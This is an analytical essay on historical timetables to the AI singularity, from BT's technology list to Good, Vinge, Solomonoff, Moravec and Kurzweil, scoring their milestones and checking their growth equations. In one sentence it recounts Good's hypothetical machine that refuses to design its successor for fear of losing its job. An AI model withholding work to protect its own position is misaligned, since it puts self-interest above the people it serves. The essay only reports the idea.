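# Timetables to the AI singularity, and forecasts of self-improving software and AI personhood

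## What a timetable to the singularity claims, and how to score one

A timetable to the AI singularity is a published list of future stages in the development of artificial intelligence, in a stated order and usually with dates, that leads up to the point where machines become more intelligent than people. Engineers, futurists, companies and amateurs have drawn up such lists since the 1960s. The British telecommunications company BT kept one for years, with entries on everything from toothpaste to space travel. Neild and Pearson (2005), in *2005 BT Technology Timeline*, included these four:

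- Computers that write most of their own software: 2013–2017
- Human knowledge exceeded by machine knowledge: 2016–2020
- Electronic life form given basic rights: 2016–2020
- Robots physically and mentally superior to humans: 2030s

Each entry in a timetable is a milestone, a stage described clearly enough that people should be able to tell later whether it has happened. Common milestones include AI systems that help make themselves or their successors more capable (self-improvement), machines with legal rights, and machines that make people richer. Judging a timetable requires first working out which meaning of "singularity" it uses and what kind of event each entry predicts, because both vary.

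### Three senses of "singularity"

One sense of "singularity" is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and others later called it the "singularity".

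Whether such a loop runs away depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements of about the same size that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10), and then the process dies out. If *k* is above 1, the total grows until it reaches some physical limit. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated *k* above 1 as the strong form of the claim and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop by what the machines must be able to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

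Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on how far ahead people can predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, "our models must be discarded", because the new regime will differ from the human past as much as people differ from the lower animals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay restates this reasoning with a chess example, in which you would have to play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. That seems right about moves, but a weak player can still predict the winner with some confidence, so coarser forecasts may still be possible.

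The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the term differently, to mean accelerating change. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the first decade of this century is worth 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240. The total is 20,460 years, which matches his figure of about twenty thousand for the century. Kurzweil acknowledged that such a curve is finite at every date, and wrote that the growth would only *look* vertical to people who had not merged with their technology.

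Vinge and Kurzweil both cite a remark from the 1950s in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Kurzweil took it as an early statement of his own view. Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary progress, and added that without superhuman minds the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches". So Vinge would not count a century of Kurzweil's doublings as a singularity if it produced no machine more intelligent than a person.

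Yudkowsky's main point was that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another, while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending the hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On Vinge's view nobody can see that far, and on Good's the trend should have broken sharply upward long before. BT's futurologists Neild and Pearson ran into this difficulty. They predicted robots superior to humans in body and mind in the 2030s, and humanoid robots beating the England football team in the 2050s. That future is possible if change merely accelerates, but very strange if machines far cleverer than people have been redesigning themselves for twenty years.

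### What machines can do and what people decide

"Computers that write most of their own software" is a capability milestone. It is met when machines can do the task, which people can check by running them, although the word "most" also makes it depend on how widely programmers choose to use them. "Electronic life form given basic rights" is a decision milestone, because a parliament or a court has to act. Legislators might not act even if a machine had every ability its designers hoped for, and they could grant a right to a machine with few abilities.

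Some entries depend on both technical progress and institutional decisions. For example, Neild and Pearson expected an AI to gain a PhD in the 2020s, which requires a program that can do original research and a university willing to enrol it.

Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. A trend of that kind may help predict when machines will be able to do a task, but not when a parliament will vote on their rights. Vinge argued that human decisions hardly matter here, because the competitive advantage of automation is so great that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. But that argument is about prohibitions, and no comparable pressure obviously pushes a state to give machines rights. Even a reader who accepts it therefore has no reason to expect the rights to arrive on the same schedule as the abilities.

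### Legal personhood, consciousness and moral status

Legal personhood is the capacity, granted by law, to hold rights or duties in one's own name, as people and companies do. These may include owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued, paying tax, being liable for damage, voting and standing for office. Lawmakers can grant some of them without the others. A company can own a building and sue its tenants, and a small child can inherit money, but neither can vote in a general election.

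BT's list also gives separate dates for different parts of legal personhood. Neild and Pearson put both basic rights for an electronic life form and an AI member of parliament in 2016–2020, and voting rights for AI entities in the 2020s, so an AI might sit in parliament before any AI could vote. "AI becomes a legal person" is therefore too vague to serve as a milestone unless it names the right or duty and the country.

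Legal personhood is often confused with consciousness and moral status. Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be a particular creature. A computer system that had it would be a digital mind, if such a thing can exist. A being has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake. A company is a legal person but presumably feels nothing. Most people believe that a dog feels pain and that cruelty wrongs it, yet the law in most countries treats dogs as property. A law that gave an AI system the right to hold a bank account would therefore not be evidence that the system was conscious, and proof of consciousness would not by itself give the system any legal rights.

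Ian Pearson, one of the two editors of the BT list, predicted that robots would be fully conscious and superhumanly intelligent by 2020, and that they would have rights by then, according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. Anyone can check the prediction about rights against the law, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody could have scored that part of the forecast in 2020, and nobody can now.

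### Dates, order and causal links

Anyone who publishes a timetable makes three claims: that the stages will come at certain dates, that they will come in a certain order, and that each stage helps bring about the next. Each claim can be wrong without the others being wrong. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument that such a machine would design better ones can't be tested until one exists. BT's list, by contrast, gives plenty of dates but hardly any explanation of why one entry should lead to another.

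Linking the stages of a timetable makes it more persuasive, but the whole timetable is less likely to hold than any one stage. If a timetable has five stages, and each has an 80% chance of arriving on schedule provided that the earlier ones did, the chance that the first two both arrive on schedule is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance falls to 51% for three stages, 41% for four, and about 33% for all five. A forecaster can therefore feel sure of every stage and still be twice as likely to be wrong as right about the whole timetable. For an 80% chance that all five arrive on schedule, each stage would need a chance of about 96%.

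The 33% is the probability of the full sequence, though, and the last stage may be more likely than that if there are other ways to reach it. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence (computers that wake up, networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain) and counted their number as a reason for confidence. If each route had only a 20% chance and the four were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The combined chance must be lower than that because, by Vinge's own account, every route except the biological one depends heavily on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would set back three of them.

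A delay in one stage also delays every stage that depends on it. For example, a forecast might have five stages due in 2010, 2015, 2020, 2025 and 2030, each needing five years of work after the one before. If the first arrives in 2018, the others move to 2023, 2028, 2033 and 2038. Every stage is then eight years late, but the forecaster misjudged only one interval, so a critic who counts five failures is counting the same mistake five times. Smaller errors also accumulate. If each interval has a typical error of three years, independent of the rest, the typical error on the fifth date is 3 × √5, or nearly seven years. A stage that arrives before its supposed cause damages the theory more than a delay does, because it shows that the cause was not necessary.

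### Rules for scoring

A fair score needs labels that two people would apply in the same way. Five are enough:

- Met in its window: the event happened as worded, after publication and before the window closed.
- Met late: the event happened, but after the window had closed.
- Not met: the window has closed and the event has not happened.
- Window still open: the event has not happened and time remains.
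- Too vague to judge: people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it had happened.

A scorer checks for vagueness first, because the other labels can't be applied until the event is defined. A forecast for "the 2020s" runs to the end of 2029, and a forecast for a single year runs to the last day of that year. Vinge was more careful about this than most. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, that period has not ended.

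The words "after publication" are needed because some predictions describe things that have already happened. In a Straight Dope message board thread titled *Is the 'Technology Timeline Whitepaper' accurate?*, readers went through an earlier edition of the BT list. One remarked that computers writing most of their own software had been the headline when FORTRAN was invented. FORTRAN is a 1950s programming language whose compiler turns formulas into machine instructions that programmers had previously written by hand. If a compiler counts as writing software, the prediction had come true half a century before BT published it.

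Scorers also have to check the original forecast, because summaries change its wording and dates. The Mirror's *Futures Market* (2005) reported that there would be "calls for" robots' rights to be safeguarded in 2016–2020, but BT's own list has an electronic life form being *given* rights. A single newspaper column calling for robots' rights could satisfy the Mirror's version. Elon University files the entry on self-written software under 2016–2025, but BT's window was 2013–2017, so a scorer using the university's list would allow eight extra years.

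Neild and Pearson wrote of "what we are predicting will happen" but added a disclaimer in the next sentence that they were only calling the entries possible. If they meant only that, almost no outcome could count against them. To score a timetable, we have to treat a date printed beside an event as a forecast.

BT's forecast "Human knowledge exceeded by machine knowledge" is a good test of these rules because it sounds so definite. BT repeated it for years. AFCEA's *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an article about an earlier BT calendar, gives 2020 as the date, the edition that the message-board readers discussed gives 2017, and the 2005 list gives 2016–2020. None of the three versions includes a definition, and one of the readers wrote beside the entry, "not sure what they mean by this".

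If the entry refers to the amount of information stored, it was not a forecast, because computers held more text than any person could remember well before 2005. If it means that a machine can answer a wider range of factual questions than any one person, the verdict would be "met late", because that is probably true of today's language models and probably was not in 2020. If it means that machines know more than all of humanity put together, including unwritten know-how, "not met" looks right, although nobody has a way to measure this. Anybody could have checked a prediction that by 2020 one program would outscore a panel of specialists on a fixed set of examination papers in twenty subjects. BT's wording is too vague to judge, but the entry should still count in BT's total, because leaving out vague entries makes a list look better the more of them it has.

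## The first ordered sequences from Good to Solomonoff, 1965 to 1985

The earliest forecasts of machine intelligence gave a date but no stages. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He expected the computer to need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary personal computers had roughly that much memory by 2000, but no program could yet play the game that well. Large language models now can, using far more memory, so the forecast scores "met late".

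Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of forecasts, dates this to 1965, which makes it due in 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to a 1960 paper, which makes it due in 1980. The forecast scores "not met" on both dates. Simon still expected people to have work, because of comparative advantage. He argued that even if machines could do every job, it would make economic sense to give people the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest, and he named rough manual work and face-to-face service among them. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, treats this principle as the basis of Simon's whole analysis.

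### Good's argument, step by step

Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records. Good supplied a mechanism, the intelligence explosion. His argument of 1965 has four steps:

1. People learn to build a machine with ordinary human intellectual abilities.
2. For about double the cost, they could build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person.
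3. That machine could design better ones, which sets off the explosion and leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 2 answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the budget would produce an ultraintelligent one. He offered no evidence for the figure. He had made a similar assumption about a wider range of intelligence in 1962, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of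 a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. If the step from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton is much harder than he supposed, a human-level machine could exist for a long time without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Good also considered a machine that refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, an idea he took from a science-fiction story. He replied that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. His reply doesn't address a willing machine for which each improvement is harder than the last.

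The paper also gives a rough sequence of events. Good expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve feats that would attract large research grants. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not follow within the twentieth century, and that the intelligence explosion would come after it. He guessed that the machine would use a very large artificial neural network, handle ordinary language with ease and learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement. He also suggested that short-range radio might connect the artificial neurons. Apart from the radio, his description fits today's language models rather well.

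Good kept changing his forecast. In 1959, according to Muehlhauser, he estimated that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which puts it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess. All these dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

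### Solomonoff's seven milestones

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out seven lettered milestones in the development of AI, estimated the time between them and wrote equations for the last stretch. He trained as a physicist and was one of about ten people at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, as *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* records. He is best known for algorithmic probability, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, dates this work to 1960.

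Forecasts of this kind were rare by then. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the failed optimism of the 1960s. The collection of predictions he examined does not include Solomonoff's and has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz.

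| Milestone | What it requires | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth conference, the start of modern AI | Already past (1956) |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including "creative" problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
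| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | The same as C |
| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that of the computer science community | About 11 years from the start of his growth model |

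Solomonoff called B "the most critical bottleneck". His theory would have to cover how a machine learns, how it invents and tests new concepts, how it stores information in a useful form, and how to run all this on actual computers. He thought that too few people were working on such theories and that the commercial boom in expert systems was drawing away bright graduate students. An expert system applies many rules that programmers have collected from specialists in one narrow field. One such system, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

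He doubted that expert systems could replace a theory. They imitate conscious thinking, and he believed that much of the interesting thinking is unconscious. Adding more rules might be enough if the unconscious mind works the same way as conscious reasoning, but many people suspected that it works differently, in which case expert systems would be seriously limited.

For milestone C, Solomonoff had two failed attempts to draw on. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general AI program, to improve its own methods. The other attempt was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, and stored them in a form it could modify. Solomonoff reported that Eurisko had been successful in several problem areas, but that Lenat had not managed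 to get it to devise good heuristics for itself. Lenat remained optimistic. Rules for inventing rules are hard to judge because a program has to try out the rules they produce, which takes far longer and gives much noisier results than playing a game to test a rule for winning it.

For milestone D, Solomonoff thought that a machine would have to learn English, perhaps starting with simple sentences as a child does, because the meaning of a word shifts so much with context that programming every nuance by hand would be too arduous. Once a machine could read, it would have access to the world's electronic databases, and its abilities could grow quickly.

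Solomonoff expected the gap between E and F to depend mostly on cost. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because engineers could copy the first machine's memory. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were behind progress in computing, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them.

### The growth model

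For the stretch up to G, Solomonoff assumed that machines working as computer scientists would make computing cheaper, which would pay for more machines. His model has five quantities:

- *t* is the time in years from the start of the model.
- *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, with *x* = 1 at the start.
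- *R* is the rate of spending on AI computers. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- *A* sets how fast a community of size 1 makes computing cheaper. He took the cost to halve every four years, so *A* = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733 per year.

Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first means that the community grows by the amount spent multiplied by what each dollar buys. The second means that the percentage rate of improvement in computing is proportional to the number of scientists working on it, so doubling the community cuts the time it takes to halve the cost of computing from four years to two.

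The second equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Dividing the first by it gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), or Ac dc = R dx. Integrating from the start, where *c* and *x* are both 1, gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). Adding *R* to both sides turns the right-hand side into Rx, which is dc/dt, so:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Without spending, *c* stays at 1, but it grows for any positive *R*. Once *c* is large, its growth rate is nearly proportional to its square, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last. Going from 10 to 20 takes about seven months, and going from 20 to 40 takes about three and a half. Because the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many of these doublings fit into a finite time, and *c* reaches infinity on a definite date.

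The equation has an exact solution, which can be used to check Solomonoff's figures. For *R* above A/2, the time to infinity is T = 2 arctan(b)/(Ab), where b = √(2R/A − 1). For *R* below A/2, the arctangent becomes a logarithm.

| *R* | Time to infinity as Solomonoff printed it | Time by exact integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

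His times are all about a tenth of a year too long, perhaps because he solved the equation numerically in steps, but the error doesn't matter to the forecast. Spending matters strikingly little, since cutting it a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than five times as long.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but for later ones "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore claimed only that the community's capacity would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, and called that milestone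 G. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, computers and the rest of the past century's science in one year.

Even the hundredfold claim depends heavily on the part of the curve he distrusted. With *R* = 0.1, *c* reaches 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then a dollar has to buy roughly 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, and the price of computing has to be halving every two weeks, which is less time than it takes to build a chip factory. If the machines did not speed up the fall in price and it kept halving every four years, *c* would reach only about 4.3 after eleven years.

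So the explosion depends almost entirely on the assumption that twice as many scientists make computing cheaper twice as fast. The computing profession has grown many times over since 1985, and prices have not started halving every few months. If each halving of the cost instead takes twice as much research as the one before, the second equation becomes d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x. With the same spending, the feedback still exists, but *c* settles into doubling about every five years and never reaches infinity.

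### Counting from a theory and counting from a price

The years in Solomonoff's paper come from two separate calculations. One measures intervals from milestone B, which has no fixed date. The other starts from the price of hardware. He guessed that in 1985 a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10 million, so ten thousand of them would cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, the ten thousand machines would cost about $100 million in 2025, when the growth model starts. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives *R* = 0.1 and puts the infinity point about eleven years later, around 2036.

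The transcriber of the essay's online copy added calendar ranges for every milestone at the start, such as 1986–2035 for B and 2022–2076 for G. The accompanying note puts B 1 to 50 years after milestone A, but A was in 1956 and the range clearly runs from 1985. The transcriber also read "a few years" before E as ten. Three would be just as fair, and would move G to 2015–2069. The ranges also add eleven years after F, but the equations count those years from before machines have contributed anything. With *R* = 0.1, the machines match the human community (*c* = 2) after about 5.3 years, so the hardware calculation puts F around 2030 and G around 2036.

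The two calculations are consistent only if a milestone E machine exists by 2025, since cheap hardware can't do research without the right software. Given the gaps between milestones, meeting that date required the general theory by some time between 2012 and 2017.

In two afterthoughts to the paper, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of hardware equivalent to a brain by a factor of 3 to 10, which would mean a delay of 6 to 13 years at the rate of improvement he assumed. But he thought he had probably overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the scientific community by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far more fully than separate people can.

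His four-year halving time was too long. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a 2015 phone, performs 2.9 million times as many arithmetic operations per second as an IBM 704, a 1954 computer. Doubling every four years over those 61 years would give a factor of only about 39,000, and the phone was also vastly cheaper. If the IBM machine cost a thousand times as much, which is probably an underestimate, the cost of computing halved about every 1.9 years. This comparison covers only two machines, and the pace varied from decade to decade, but the gap is too large for the four-year figure to be right.

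A better estimate of the hardware trend would have made Solomonoff's forecast worse. With a two-year halving time, the thousandfold fall would be complete by 2005. *A* would also double, so the model would reach infinity about seven years later instead of eleven, around 2012. No machine was close to milestone E by then. As with Turing's forecast, the hardware was ready well before anyone knew how to program it.

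### The milestones in 2026

Milestone D is the easiest to score. It has been met, because language models can read almost any English text and use what they have read to answer questions. A strict reader could object that Solomonoff wanted the machine to absorb material "just as a human does", whereas a model forgets much of its training text and usually keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends. Solomonoff was right that the machine would have to learn the language from examples.

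Whether Solomonoff's milestone C has been reached depends on the word "usefully". AI laboratories now use language models to write code and run experiments for the next models, which satisfies his wording. But people still choose most of the goals and decide which changes to keep, so someone who takes C to mean a machine that improves itself unaided will say it has not happened.

E is disputed because "near that of a human" could refer to an average adult or to a good specialist. In mathematics, one of the fields he had in mind, the best models solve problems that most professionals cannot, and E looks met there on either reading. The models are less reliable over long projects in experimental science and industry. F is not met, since no collection of AI systems can yet replace the computer science community, but its forecast period has not ended. If B could come as late as 2035, F could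 come after 2050 and still fit the forecast.

The dispute over B matters most, because Solomonoff made everything else depend on it. In *2006*, a look back at 75 years of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) held that the theory of AI had become a full formal science in the new millennium, with proofs of optimality for agents in unknown environments. On that view, B arrived roughly on time. But Solomonoff also asked for a way to run the theory on real computers, and no computer can calculate his own algorithmic probability exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will never finish running. The neural networks behind language models do run on real computers, and one training method works for many kinds of problem. But that method is hardly a theory, since nobody can use it to work out in advance what a given network will be able to do. People who agree on all of this can still disagree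 about whether B has been reached, so B is too vague to judge.

Whether or not the formal results count as B, B was not the bottleneck Solomonoff took it for. If they count, C and D were due by about 2017 and came somewhat late. Some researchers see a language model's training as a rough approximation to Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, but engineers developed these models largely by experiment and did not need the optimality proofs. If the formal results don't count, C and D arrived before the theory that was supposed to make them possible. Solomonoff did allow that people might get "something that is superficially like Milestone E" without a general theory, but his example was Japan's plan to run a great many expert systems on one very fast computer.

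## Timetables based on the price of computing, from Moravec to Kurzweil

Solomonoff's guess at the price of a brain's worth of computing was one of several inputs to his forecast. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts almost entirely on that kind of figure. They estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to work out the year when a machine that powerful would cost about as much as a personal computer. One attraction of this method is that anyone with better figures can redo the calculation.

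### From a retina to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement, and updates them about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gave Moravec a figure of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

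Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, which is about 1/30 of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible.

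The price comes next. Some supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his figure, but he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful and cheap. He therefore asked when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS. In Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, the example of a current machine is a new Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, so in the middle of 1999 a thousand dollars bought about 300. Getting from 300 to 100 million takes a little over 18 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Each rate gives a different date:

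| Computing power of a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million MIPS | 2018 | 2027 | 2036 |
| 1 billion MIPS | 2021 | 2032 | 2043 |
| 10 billion MIPS | 2025 | 2037 | 2050 |

His own answer, the 2020s, fits the middle column. If his estimate for the brain was ten times too low, the date comes only 3.3 doublings later, or five years at the 18-month rate. The doubling time matters far more, since raising it from 12 months to 24 makes the date 18 years later.

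This helps Moravec, because his brain estimate is shaky. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998) raised several objections. Anders Sandberg thought the figure might be 10 or 100 times too small, because the retina is thin and highly regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His rough alternative divided the cortex into about 10⁸ groups of neurons, linked each group to 1% of the others, and assumed that every link carries 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that requires 10 billion MIPS, the bottom row of the table. Moravec replied that counting signals measures how busy the tissue is, and that a programmer only has to reproduce the result, "not the fuss in doing it".

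Moravec had already revised the figure twice. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in 1974 he put the brain at a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a matching machine in about ten years. In *Mind Children* (1988) he raised the figure to 10 trillion, which he expected a $10,000 computer to supply by 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he raised it to 100 trillion (the same 100 million MIPS), which he expected a $1,000 computer to supply by about 2030. Between the two books, the computing he required per dollar rose a hundredfold, which should have delayed his date by ten years at the 18-month doubling rate. The date hardly moved because prices had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had assumed.

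The hardware forecast has held up fairly well. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in 2022 at $1,599, performs about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or some 52 trillion per $1,000. That is about half of what Moravec predicted, with several years left before his forecast date. However, a graphics card is much less flexible than the general-purpose computer he had in mind, and ordinary processors are well behind the forecast.

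### Four generations of robots

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, added a forecast of what the machines would do, which can't be read from a price curve alone. He described a sequence of "universal robots", general-purpose machines for physical work, with each generation roughly matching a stage in the evolution of animals.

| Generation | Dates | Onboard computing | Rough equivalent | New ability |
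|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | Finding its way around and handling everyday objects |
| 2 | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning on the job |
| 3 | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| 4 | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

A first-generation robot that finds a kitchen counter too narrow for a step in its program is stuck until someone supplies new software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then probably finds a way. A third-generation robot rehearses the job in simulation and gets it right the first time. A fourth-generation robot can take an instruction as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot" and work out the program for itself, at which point robots begin designing their successors. Each generation would carry about as much computing on board as the factory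 supercomputers that had trained the one before it, so the sequence depends on the price of computing.

No company had a first-generation robot on the market by 2010. Most robots that households were buying then were vacuum cleaners. The second generation did not arrive in its forecast decade either. High-end desktop computers had already reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999, so a lack of computing power did not cause these delays. The forecast period for the third generation runs to the end of 2030.

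The order in which Moravec expected machines to gain abilities also looks doubtful now. He put reasoning and understanding language in the last generation, and his 1998 paper compared progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem-proving, with movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction as the highest peaks. He was right that hand-eye coordination would take a long time, since robots still struggle to clear a table, but wrong to expect conversation to take as long, since language models already converse fluently. In his defence, he wrote in 1993 that reasoning is in an absolute sense much easier than perceiving and acting, and he expected ordinary AI research to keep improving reasoning separately while robots caught up.

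Moravec expected cheap hardware capable of human-level performance in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence only by 2050. The gap of twenty years or more is in effect his allowance for software, which he did not derive from a trend line.

Moravec expected robots to displace so many workers that sharing out the remaining work would cut the average working day almost to nothing. Most people might then earn their living by amusing one another. But the service economy of his day depended on customers who earned money in farming and manufacturing, and the robots that replaced them would not buy services. Money would accumulate with the owners of the robot industries, and in the extreme case warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford.

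He thought voters would prevent this. They could tax the robot companies and distribute the money through the pension system, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He also cited a proposal by James Albus, an automation researcher in the US government, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. He compared life around 2050 to life in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, where oil revenue and foreign labour already filled the role he expected robots to fill.

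Moravec's forecast is unusual in that he expected machines to have some legal personhood but never the vote. Robot companies would own property and make contracts, as companies already do. But he saw no precedent or motive for letting robots vote, and he thought engineers could build them to enjoy their servitude. The vote would be one of the few advantages people kept, and they would use it mainly to protect their pensions. Anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited power would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave the Earth.

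### Vinge's window

Vinge also based his forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 on the price and power of hardware. He inferred these dates directly from the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computers. He gave no estimate of the brain's computing power, no price and no doubling time, so readers cannot recalculate his dates as they can Moravec's. The curve also has no bearing on the biological route, one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, and he gave no separate reason to expect that route to succeed by 2030.

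### Kurzweil's forecasts for four years

Kurzweil made the method famous in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second. The total is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020, some years before Moravec's machine, because he assumed that the price of computing would fall faster. The book makes dozens of separate predictions about life in each of the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

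In 2009, people would mainly use portable computers and typically have at least a dozen on and around their bodies, some in jewellery, connected by a "body LAN". Students would have machines that weighed less than a pound and operate them by voice and stylus. Software would do most of the instruction, and teachers would look after motivation and well-being. People who spoke different languages would commonly talk through translating telephones, and cars would steer themselves on intelligent roads. Matching one human brain would still take a supercomputer.

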